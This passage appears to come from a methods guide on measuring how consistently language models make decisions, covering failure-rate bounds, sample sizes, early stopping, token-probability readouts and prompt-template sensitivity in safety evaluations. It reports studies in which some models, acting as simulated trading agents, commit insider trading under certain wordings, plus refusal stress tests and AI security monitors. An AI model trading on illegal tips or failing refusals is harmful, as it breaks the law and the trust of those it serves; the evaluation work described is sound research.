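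A majority vote also can't correct systematic errors that repeated answers from one model may share, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out. Where the right answers are known, two runs per scenario are enough to show how much voting could help. Suppose a model is right in 80% of all runs. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every scenario, two runs of the same scenario disagree 32% of the time, and voting over many runs would bring accuracy close to 100%. If instead it is always right on 80% of the scenarios and always wrong on the rest, the two runs never disagree and voting gains nothing. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses this reasoning to derive upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of a vote of any size.

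### Ruling out a rare failure

In safety work the rare decision is often the important one. If a model fails with probability f in each run, n runs all succeed with probability (1−f)ⁿ. A researcher who has seen no failures can exclude, with 95% confidence, any f that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The upper limit therefore solves (1−f)ⁿ = 0.05:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 20 runs give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 14% on the failure rate. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 runs without a failure, and to 0.1% after 2,995. A one-sided limit suits a claim that the failure rate is no higher than a given value. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at roughly 3.7/n for n runs without a failure.

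One failure in 300 runs raises the one-sided limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To report a 1% limit even after one failure, a researcher should plan for about 475 runs.

The same formula shows how likely a test is to reveal a failure. Under template A, it takes 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing CONTINUE at least once.

The limit applies only to what the researcher sampled, so 300 runs of template A bound the failure rate only under template A. Running 300 scenarios once each estimates the average failure rate across scenarios, but the pooled interval can be too narrow. Zhou and Wen (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that such intervals were about half as wide as they should be for claims about new coding problems. Small failure rates also matter under heavy use, since a 1% rate over 100,000 requests produces 1,000 failures.

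### Comparing two configurations

The difference between two estimated probabilities is less certain than either of them, because both contribute error:

SE of the difference = √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

With 60 runs each, template B's interval would typically be about 0.70 to 0.90 and template C's about 0.50 to 0.74. The interval for the difference between them is 0.02 to 0.34, which excludes zero even though the templates' own intervals overlap. Researchers should calculate the interval for the difference directly, because the overlap could lead them to conclude that the templates don't differ.

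Sixty runs may still be too few when planning an experiment, because the estimates could easily come out closer together than the true values. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% false-alarm rate. For equal numbers of runs, this requires about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

in each configuration. Distinguishing B from C takes 96 runs each. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.75 takes nearly 1,100 each, since the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

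Showing that two templates are equivalent also takes many runs. Finding no difference in 20 runs is weak evidence of equivalence, because most differences would not show up in so few runs. If both probabilities are near 0.8, estimating the difference to within ±0.05 takes 492 runs per template.

### Stopping early

All of these numbers apply only if the researcher fixed n in advance. Stopping once the results look clear would save many runs on steady prompts, but with ordinary intervals, each look at the results adds another chance of a false finding. Suppose that two templates have identical probabilities, and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false finding is about 14%, and with ten looks it is about 19%.

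Throwing away disappointing data is worse. Suppose a researcher wants ten HALTs in ten runs of template B, and discards the batch and starts again whenever a CONTINUE turns up. Template B continues in one run out of five, so each batch has an 11% chance of being all HALTs. The chance of getting at least one such batch in five attempts is 43%.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough fails badly with the simple interval, although the rule seems more neutral. Under template A, there is a 74% chance that the first ten runs all end in HALT. The interval then has zero width, so the researcher stops with an estimate of exactly 1.

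*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a fixed-sample interval keeps its guarantee only at the number of queries chosen beforehand, and recommends a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each run, built so that all of them contain the true value together with 95% probability. A researcher can then stop at any moment for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points:

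δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and the margin after n runs is √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

The δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that any interval misses the true probability is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the margin after 100 runs is ±0.26, compared with about ±0.10 for a fixed sample at p = 0.5. Reaching ±0.10 takes about 890 runs instead of 97. More elaborate constructions give tighter intervals, but this simple one uses more runs than it saves in most small pilots.

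Checking the results at a few planned points takes fewer runs. If the researcher plans five checks and uses a 99% interval at each, the chance that any of the intervals misses the true probability is at most about 5%. A 99% interval with a margin of ±0.10 needs 166 runs at p = 0.5, and clear cases can stop earlier.

Sequential methods suit questions with a definite threshold. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples one prompt repeatedly until the interval for its violation rate lies entirely above or below a chosen limit. *CITE* (2026) samples until it can certify which answer is most common. Because its guarantee allows for early stopping, *CITE* certified answers up to 8.7 percentage points less often than a fixed-sample method, which has no valid guarantee if the researcher stops early.

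*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the researcher starts with a prior distribution over p and updates it after each run. The updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping does not affect it. However, if the researcher stops when the results look good, the 95% intervals are not guaranteed to contain a particular true value of p 95% of the time. That guarantee requires a confidence sequence or interim checks planned in advance. The Bayesian method also requires that the model stay the same throughout and that scenarios come in random order. If the easy scenarios come first, stopping early will overstate the model's performance. The paper notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, can shuffle the scenarios but does not do so by default.

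### Reading the probability from the tokens

A researcher can sometimes avoid repeated sampling altogether by reading the model's token probabilities just before it writes HALT or CONTINUE, and rescaling the two relevant values to add up to 1:

P(HALT) = M(HALT) / [M(HALT) + M(CONTINUE)]

M is the probability of the tokens that begin each label, which *General Decision Models* (2026) calls the First-Token Decision Readout. It takes a single pass through the model and has no sampling error, so one call under template C would return 0.62. Sampling would need hundreds of runs to get close to that value.

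Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used this method with a small Llama model acting as a security monitor that had to escalate or dismiss an alert. They took the ten most probable tokens and counted any that matched a label or at least its first three letters. Their checks show that a readout does not control for the order in which the prompt lists the options. For one alert, the probability of dismissal was 0.317 when the prompt named escalation first and 0.374 when it named dismissal first.

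Magistrali and Shani's server returned the same values whether they requested a temperature of 0 or 0.7, so they applied the temperature themselves. For template C, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would raise P(HALT) from 0.62 to 0.67. Other servers may apply the temperature before returning the values, so applying it again would give the wrong probability.

The hosted services that *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) examined returned only the 20 most probable tokens. A rare choice may be missing from that list, and the readout then can't estimate the rare failures that are hardest to find by sampling. Rescaling can also hide answers that begin with neither choice. If HALT has a probability of 0.31, CONTINUE 0.19, and the openings of longer replies 0.50, the formula returns 0.62 for HALT although half of all answers begin some other way. Free-text refusals have no single opening token to read.

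The readout fails for a more basic reason once the model reasons before answering. Its decision then depends on which chain of reasoning it happens to write:

P(HALT) = Σ P(chain) × P(HALT | chain), over all possible chains

Reading the token probabilities before the reasoning starts measures a different configuration, in which the model answers immediately. *Do Stop Me Now* did this deliberately by inserting an empty block of thinking into the prompt before reading the first token. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), the largest model makes an initial readout and starts reasoning only when that readout is uncertain. On the cases sent to reasoning, accuracy rose from 57% to 93%, with 1,783 errors corrected and 94 new ones introduced. About 39% of those cases changed from wrong to right or the reverse, so the first readout was a poor guide to the final decision.

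Reading the probabilities after the reasoning gives the probability for one chain only, so it doesn't solve the problem either. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that token probabilities in the final answer were higher and more concentrated after written reasoning than with direct prompts. A probability of 0.99 for HALT may mean only that this chain led to HALT, while another would have led to CONTINUE.

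The remedy is to generate several chains and average the readouts at their ends, as *General Decision Models* does. This brings back sampling, but it takes fewer runs than counting final answers. The reduction shrinks as the chains' readouts get closer to 0 or 1. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40% of chains lead to HALT with probability 0.1 and 60% with probability 0.9. For a margin of ±0.10, counting final answers takes 94 runs and averaging readouts takes 60. If the chains end at 0.01 and 0.99 instead, averaging takes only about 4% fewer runs.

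Magistrali and Shani's data also show why a researcher should not mix a readout with a written answer. Their program drew each agent's choice from the readout probability, separately from the text the model generated. When agents could see each other's reasons, the drawn choice contradicted the written reason in 27.2% of decisions. The probabilities may have been accurate, but the model did not produce those choices and explanations together in one run.

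### Broadwater's repeated-sampling study

Broadwater applied binomial estimates to safety failures in a procedure called Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing. The name comes from reliability engineering, where engineers raise the heat or voltage to make a component's faults appear sooner. Broadwater's procedure raises the sampling temperature or slightly changes the prompt, then runs the model repeatedly to estimate how often it fails.

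In the pilot, the small Gemma model had average failure rates of 5.5% at a temperature of 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater included the highest setting to check that failures responded to temperature, then capped the temperature at 0.8 in the main phase as closer to ordinary use. The main phase tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model on five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each prompt received 100 runs at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

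Broadwater expected failures to be more common at higher temperatures and so used fewer runs there. In the main phase, failures mostly did not increase with temperature. Three models had fairly stable failure rates, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at a temperature of 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The design therefore used the fewest runs at high temperatures, where repeated answers vary most. For one prompt with a failure probability near one half, 20 runs give a margin of error of ±0.22.

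The pilot also predicted the size of the main result poorly. At a temperature of 0, Gemma's failure rate was 5.5% in the pilot and 19.5% on the new prompts in the main phase. The obvious explanation is the change in prompts, but the two phases may also have counted failures differently. Only 5.4% of Gemma's main-phase responses were harmful, and most of the other failures were responses that did not clearly refuse.

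Broadwater mainly argues that shallow tests hide differences between models. With three runs per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.989. With 100 runs, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. The number of runs can't explain most of this contrast, because extra runs make an average less noisy without pushing it up or down. The shallow test gives half a point for a response that fails to refuse but isn't harmful. On that scale, the labels from the 100-run test imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature, and chance could hardly explain Gemma's gap of 0.10 over 270 runs. Something else probably changed, perhaps the scoring.

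The number of failure-free prompts does depend on the number of runs, but predictably. Every model in the study had fewer of them in the test with more runs. A prompt that fails 3% of the time will show no failures in 91% of three-run tests but only 5% of hundred-run tests, so the share of failure-free prompts would fall even if the model had not changed.

Small departures from the independence that Broadwater assumes matter when n is large. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of 0.01, 100 runs carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. The problem is worse at temperature 0 because many of the 100 answers are near copies of each other.

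Repeated runs can be cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing one model on 225 prompts cost about $0.06 with three runs per prompt and $0.95 with 50, including the cost of the judge.

### Two common rules of thumb

Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and suggests stopping at that point. Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026) used a similar rule in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*. They had a model score one photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times, drew subsets of different sizes, and plotted the error of the average. The error fell in proportion to 1/√n, and the curve looked flat from about 50 runs, so they scored every image 50 times.

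The error in an estimated decision probability falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so the error at 200 runs is half the error at 50. On linear axes this curve always seems to flatten, but where it does so depends on the range plotted. It looks flat after a few dozen runs if the plot ends at 100, and after a few hundred if it ends at 5,000, although the error is still falling in both cases. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight downward line.

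A steady running average is equally uninformative. After 50 runs, one more run can move the average by at most two percentage points, whatever the true probability. The average will settle under both templates A and C, but at 50 runs the margin for C is still ±0.13. Curves that combine many prompts look steady even sooner, because they contain thousands of runs while each prompt has only a few dozen.

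Fifty runs were enough for the lecture boards. The readability scores for the test image were almost all 8 or 9 out of 10, so 50 runs gave a margin of about 0.1 points, which was small enough for the purpose. With the same 50 runs, a decision probability of 0.5 would have a margin of ±0.14, and a failure that occurs in 3% of runs would have a 22% chance of never appearing.

The other rule estimates the error by drawing subsets from a small set of existing runs. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, studied whether AI search engines mention a given brand, a yes-or-no outcome like HALT or CONTINUE. They collected ten runs per prompt and repeatedly drew subsets of n runs without replacement. The standard error of the share of runs mentioning the brand was 0.370 for one run, 0.081 for seven and 0.041 for nine. They recommended at least seven runs per prompt, the smallest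 number with a standard error below 0.10.

The error shrinks partly because the subsets use up the set. Two subsets of nine out of ten share at least eight runs, so they have to give similar answers, and a subset of ten would have an error of exactly zero. The published figures closely follow the formula for drawing without replacement from ten items:

SE = 0.370 × √((10−n)/(9n))

Fresh runs do not have this limit. An estimate from seven new runs would have a standard error of about 0.14 or 0.15, nearly twice the published figure, and getting below 0.10 would take 14 to 16 runs. At nine runs, the true error is about three times the published figure. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are lower bounds, but they describe the true error at large n as "somewhat higher".

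Drawing the subsets with replacement removes most of this error, except when all ten runs agree. Every subset then agrees too, so the estimated error is zero, even though the Wilson interval for ten HALTs in ten runs extends down to 0.72.

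## How prompt templates change decisions and how one is chosen

Running template C many times can establish that the plant model halts 62% of the time under that template, but it can't show that the model halts 97% of the time under template A. The between-template variance measures how much the decision probability varies across templates intended to ask the same thing. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.62, it is 0.020, or a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Researchers can only estimate these probabilities, and sampling noise makes the estimates vary more than the true values. With ten runs per template, the noise would raise the expected variance from 0.020 to about 0.030, so it would account for nearly a third of the apparent template effect.

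### Wording

An experiment with a simulated stock trader shows how much wording alone can change a decision. The model acts as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy, receives a tip about an unannounced merger, and must decide whether to trade on it, which would be illegal. Researchers wrote 36 variations of a published version of this scenario, in nine sets of four. Some changed only the name of a person or company, others changed punctuation, layout or sentence structure, and some were complete rewrites. The researchers ran seven models 300 times on each formulation at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model committed insider trading.

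The Claude and GPT models in the test always refused to break the law. The other four models (from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba) were very unstable, and three of them never broke the law under one formulation but broke it in 70% to 88% of runs under another. Changing only the company's name changed Llama 3.3 70B's violation rate, which was 43% at "Meridian Partners", 53% at "Granite Capital", 77% at "WhiteStone Inc" and 88% at "Phoenix Asset Management".

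Chance can't explain a gap of 45 points. If the four names had the same true rate, the highest and lowest of four 300-run estimates would typically differ by about 6 points. That difference grows with the number of formulations, to about 12 points for 37 with the same true rate, so a maximum-minus-minimum figure means little without the number of formulations compared.

The complete rewrites are weaker evidence than the names. One of them moved the announcement to "tomorrow" and raised the loss on the stock from 7% to 8%, which might make the tip slightly more tempting to a careful reader. For all four unstable models, the published wording produced more violations than the average of the variations, so a researcher who used only that wording would have overstated how often these models break the law. The cause is unknown, but the original text may contain cues that people don't notice, or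 the models may have learned from published discussions of the scenario.

A small change in wording can turn a moral question into a different question. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier study that had found one of OpenAI's reasoning models more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The models answered two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it toward one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path.

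Himmelreich first sent each dilemma to each of four models 1,000 times with the original prompt, which refers to the problem by name and asks "Should I pull the lever?" or its footbridge equivalent. A second experiment compared that prompt with three others, using 100 runs each. One listed the answers as "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", another described the scenario in full, and the third asked whether the action was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of Yes answers in the second experiment.

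| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

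GPT-4o's 14% Yes rate on the original trolley prompt mostly reflects non-answers rather than opposition to pulling the lever. Only 17% of its responses were No, while 21% were refusals and 48% discussed the dilemma without a clear answer. Himmelreich attributes these non-answers to safety training that reacts to a request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the dilemma also asked "Should I" and GPT-4o answered Yes every time. The refusals seem to require both a request for advice and a mention of the famous problem without a description of it.

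Himmelreich treats the versions as equivalent, which is doubtful for the last one. An action can be permissible without being what someone should do, so GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge problem might reflect a distinction that many people would also draw. It might also reflect a bias toward answering "Yes". On the trolley problem, this model kept answering "Yes" even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

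The same study illustrates why templates should be tested at the same time. GPT-4o answered Yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of the 1,000 requests and in 14% of the 100 requests made nine days later, although the version name had not changed. That gap is more than four standard errors. All the figures in the table come from the later date, so this drift does not explain the differences between templates.

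### Option order and labels

A model may favour the option that comes first or has a certain label, regardless of content. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A small Llama 2 model split its valid answers 53 to 47 between "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" but kept the same 50,000 scenarios, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

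A model's habit of choosing the same case can look like a moral preference. In the original study's scenarios, the option that spared more people was Case 1 three times as often as Case 2, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have spared the larger group 75% of the time. Oh and Demberg regenerated the scenarios so that each attribute was equally likely to appear in either position. On this balanced set, one OLMo model chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios and showed almost no preference on many of the attributes.

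Larger models were steadier, but template changes still altered many of their answers. Llama 3.1 70B changed 20% of its answers when the labels became letters, 19% when the two cases swapped places, and 37% when the cases stayed in place but exchanged labels. Replacing the separator between the instructions and the scenario changed 11%. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, and this sampling noise might account for much of the separator's effect.

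### Answer format, explanations and system messages

A template also determines whether the model picks from a list or writes freely, and whether it gives its verdict before or after its explanation. The developer may put the instructions in the user's message or in a system message, a separate block of text that sets the rules for a conversation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested these choices in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts about everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, each of four models blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

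The default template asked for the verdict first and the explanation second. One alternative reversed that order, another moved the same instructions to the system message, and a third sent the post without instructions. For the third, another model read the free-text reply and assigned the label. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the default template's on 100 unaltered posts. The rerun column gives the share of all posts on which three runs of the default template did not agree.

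| Model | Rerun | Explanation first | System message | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The rerun column is an imperfect baseline. Its figures are too high for comparing pairs of verdicts, because three runs disagree more often than two (one and a half times as often when there are two labels). But the 100 posts were split equally among four verdicts, so they included many cases of shared blame or no blame, where the models were least stable. Rerunning those posts would probably have shown more disagreement than 8.3%. The template's effect on GPT-4.1 is too large for this to matter, but Claude's 11% and 13% may be partly noise.

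The direction of the changes depended on the template. Under the default template, 71% of verdicts put all the fault on one party. The figure fell to 67% when the explanation came first, and rose to 79% when the instructions were in the system message. Asking for the explanation first amounts to a brief chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning before it decides.

Free text had the largest effect. The share of verdicts against the narrator dropped from 38% to 9%, and 21% of the replies assigned no blame, many of them offering sympathy and practical advice instead. However, part of the 55% disagreement comes from inconsistent labelling. Two people who labelled 100 of these replies agreed on the five-way verdict only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was at fault.

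For comparison, deleting a sentence from the post itself or changing a trivial detail in it altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the rerun noise. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that this retelling can subtly change who seems responsible or what they seem to have intended, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

The position of the instructions can affect accuracy even within a single message. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. Some templates kept the instruction next to the text, and another put the instruction first, then the text, then a request for the answer. The instruction-first layout lowered every model's accuracy, by 6 to 47 percentage points, on two tasks with short inputs: classifying news topics and classifying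 the sentiment of film reviews. It made little difference on longer reasoning questions. A filter that labels single messages as safe or unsafe has equally short inputs, so it may have the same weakness.

Researchers who use forced choice must also decide how to handle models that decline to choose. When models refused, Scherrer and colleagues told them not to say that a language model can't answer moral questions, then excluded any remaining invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario under some template, they recorded a probability of 0.5. This makes a model that always refuses look the same as one that is evenly divided. In Himmelreich's data, excluding unclear responses raises the share of Yes answers from GPT-4o on the original trolley prompt from 14% to 45%. A separate label for non-answers lets readers see both figures.

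### Template effects that come from scoring

Some reported sensitivity to templates is only an artifact of how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each. They scored most of the answers with both a rigid method and a model judge. The rigid methods compared the token probabilities of the answer options or searched the response for text in an expected form. The judge received the correct answer and checked whether the response meant the same thing.

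Under rigid scoring, a Gemma 2 model's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. A well-designed rule can also work. For mathematics, Hua and colleagues used one that recognized equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

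Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own scoring software. When a template asked for step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy on science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. The software looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models had put it in the middle of a sentence. A better search of the same responses recovered 94% of the loss. They treat the accuracy losses from moving the instruction as real.

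Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers, and the results were less reassuring than the averages. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on a set of very difficult science questions. Twelve templates provide many chances for a change, but a researcher who cares about the decision in a particular scenario can't rely on changes in correctness cancelling out.

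The warning about scoring applies equally to decisions without a correct answer. A rule that searches for the word HALT will miss "I would shut it down". If template C elicits more answers like that, the model will appear to halt less often under C. Researchers can check whether a template effect remains by saving the responses and labelling them again with a different method.

The finding that models are stable is harder to apply to moral dilemmas. A capable model tends to reach the right answer to a science question under any reasonable wording, but a dilemma has no right answer for the decisions to converge on. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the verdicts most likely to flip were those on which a model's own reruns disagreed. They also argue that without a correct answer, nobody can dismiss the variation as error around a true value. A judge of moral verdicts also has to work from the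 response alone, without the answer key that the judge in Hua and colleagues' experiments had.

Rigid scoring also can't account for the largest effects described above. Models that had to select a verdict from a fixed list still changed more than a fifth of their verdicts when the fields were reordered. An agent that buys shares on an illegal tip has broken the law, whatever words accompany the trade. The trolley result partly supports Hua and colleagues, since much of what looked like a moral position was a failure to answer. But no judge could have turned those refusals into the Yes answers that GPT-4o gave under other wordings.

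A model judge may also reintroduce the problem it was meant to solve, because its own labels may change with the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, treats this sensitivity as a question of decision stability, since a judge returns a label from a small set. Researchers can measure it by having the judge label the same saved responses under several versions of its instructions.

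### Scoring candidate templates in a pilot

Choosing a template for stability takes five steps:

1. Write templates that contain the same facts and choices, and ask someone else to check that they pose the same question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of their rewritten posts. Both found the central conflict intact in every one, and 94% passed all the checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.
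2. Run every template on every pilot scenario the same number of times, alternating between templates.
3. Label the responses, with a separate category for refusals and unclear answers. Revise or drop any template that produces many unclear answers.
4. For each template, calculate the flip rate or the average within-prompt variance across the scenarios.
5. Keep the template with the lowest score. If the intervals for the differences between scores include zero, the pilot has not shown which template is steadier.

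With n runs of a prompt, the usual estimate of the variance is p̂(1−p̂) × n/(n−1). The factor n/(n−1) corrects for the tendency of a small number of runs to vary less than the underlying probabilities imply. Averaging this estimate over scenarios gives a score whose expected value does not depend on n, whereas the flip rate rises with n and eventually stops distinguishing between templates. The table shows the chance that the plant case receives both decisions.

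| Template | Within-prompt variance | Flip in 3 runs | Flip in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.029 | 9% | 26% |
| B | 0.160 | 48% | 89% |
| C | 0.236 | 71% | 99% |

With ten runs, B and C have almost the same flip rate, although the variance is nearly 50% higher under C. Variance is therefore the better score when the same prompt often receives different decisions across runs. The flip rate is easier to explain and works well when most prompts receive the same decision in nearly every run.

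A template that pushes every scenario toward the same choice scores well on both measures, but the resulting bias can outweigh the gain in stability. Adding a second criterion is a partial remedy. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) studied models that see images of a road with a cyclist ahead and decide whether to overtake across a double solid line or stay behind. In a stage called prompt calibration, they looked for the model and reasoning strategy whose decisions were consistent and matched driving experts' recommendations. They then kept that combination fixed while varying the time until a collision with oncoming traffic, the presence of a car behind, and the length of the wait.

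Selecting for agreement with experts rules out a combination that is consistently wrong, but it requires experts who agree. It can also bias a study toward its hypothesis. For example, Suryana and colleagues calibrated on decisions made with human reasons, such as safety and fairness, in the prompt. In their main experiment, they then tested whether including such reasons brings decisions closer to the experts' recommendations.

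### Counterbalancing option order

Counterbalancing means presenting each scenario with its options in both orders, equally often, and averaging the results. Templates A and B form such a pair because they differ only in which option comes first. The average P(HALT) is (0.97 + 0.80)/2 = 0.885, and half the difference, 0.085, is the effect of order. If one order raises the probability by a fixed amount and the other lowers it by the same amount, averaging removes the effect exactly. If the two orders instead shift the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), by equal and opposite amounts, P(HALT) without an order effect is 0.92. The plain average still describes how often the model halts when both orders are equally common.

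Labels should also vary if they might affect answers separately from position. Two options and two labels give four versions of the prompt, which together place each option in both positions under both labels. Oh and Demberg used three of the four and found that swapping the labels changed nearly twice as many of Llama 3.1 70B's answers as swapping the positions of the cases. This difference is why position and label should vary independently.

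An average across both option orders can hide a model's preference for one position. A model that always picks the second option halts in every run under one order and in none under the other, so its average halt rate is 0.5, the same as that of a model that halts in half its runs under each order. Researchers should therefore report the results for each order alongside the average. In a pilot, they can treat a large gap between the orders as a reason to rewrite the template.

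### Averaging over question forms

Researchers can also keep several templates and average over them. To estimate their marginal action likelihood, Scherrer and colleagues wrote three question styles. One labelled the actions A and B, one had the model repeat its preferred action, and one had it compare the two. They presented each style with the actions in both orders, making six question forms, and weighted all six equally. The models answered each form ten times for ambiguous scenarios and five times for clear ones, for a total of 60 or 30 runs per scenario.

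To show how much the forms disagree, Scherrer and colleagues calculated a question-form consistency score. For each form, they measured how far its distribution of choices lies from the average distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and subtracted the average of these distances from 1:

consistency = 1 − (1/K) Σ [pₖ log₂(pₖ/p̄) + (1−pₖ) log₂((1−pₖ)/(1−p̄))]

Here K is the number of forms, pₖ is the probability of the first choice under form k, and p̄ is the average of the pₖ. The score is 1 when every form gives the same probability. Templates A, B and C score about 0.90, which seems high given that their probabilities range from 0.62 to 0.97. Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold for consistency at 0.6. A model that halts 85% of the time under half of its forms and 15% under the other half would score 0.61 and count as consistent, even though its usual decision depends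 on the form. The separate probabilities are therefore more informative than the score.

Averaging requires little extra computation, because the researcher can divide the same number of runs among the forms. However, if a plant's operator will use one fixed template, the relevant probability is the one under that template, and averaging in the others obscures it. Six forms are also a small sample of all the ways to ask a question. If A, B and C were a random sample of possible templates, the standard error of their average would be about 0.10, no matter how many runs each received.

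### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects for a template's label preference. In the earlier example, it raised P(HALT) under template C from 0.62 to 0.71. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed it for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. Their prompts contained a few solved examples, and changing only the order of those examples could move accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. They traced much of the instability to biases toward labels that were frequent in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in the training data.

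If bᵢ is the probability of label i for an input without content, such as "N/A", and pᵢ is its probability for a real input, the corrected probability is

qᵢ = (pᵢ/bᵢ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ/bⱼ)

With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the model gave "N/A" a probability of 0.618 for Positive and 0.382 for Negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 0.58 for Positive and 0.42 for Negative. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, which rescale to 0.46 for Positive and 0.54 for Negative. The decision changes to Negative because the review scored lower on Positive than "N/A" did. With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.618.

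Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and in most cases reduced the variation between sets of examples. The result depends on which empty input is used. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction and between 69.1% and 79.4% with it. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where the method adds bias. When the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, "N/A" in both places looks like a match, so the supposedly neutral input favours one label.

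The same objection is serious in safety tasks, where missing information can be a reason to act. A cautious operator might well halt the plant if its log entry is blank, so a model's lean toward HALT on a blank entry may be sensible caution. Contextual calibration would remove that lean by forcing an even split on the blank entry. Researchers can use labelled examples to check whether the correction helped with film reviews, but when a decision has no agreed answer, they have to decide whether the preference on an empty input is a flaw in the template or part of the behavior under study.

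The correction works on token probabilities, so it has the same limits as the readout when the model answers in free text or reasons before deciding. It also doesn't always make decisions steadier. For example, a template that favours HALT on a blank entry may give HALT a probability of 0.80 on the real case. Removing that preference moves the probability toward 0.5, where the within-prompt variance is greatest.

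## How the reasoning strategy changes decisions and their variance

Researchers can have the plant model answer HALT or CONTINUE immediately or reason first, and the decision probability may differ between the two. Reasoning also adds more random sampling to each run. It makes an uncertain decision more stable if the model reaches the same conclusion in every run, but makes a stable decision less stable if the conclusions vary.

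### Direct answers, chains, votes and built-in thinking

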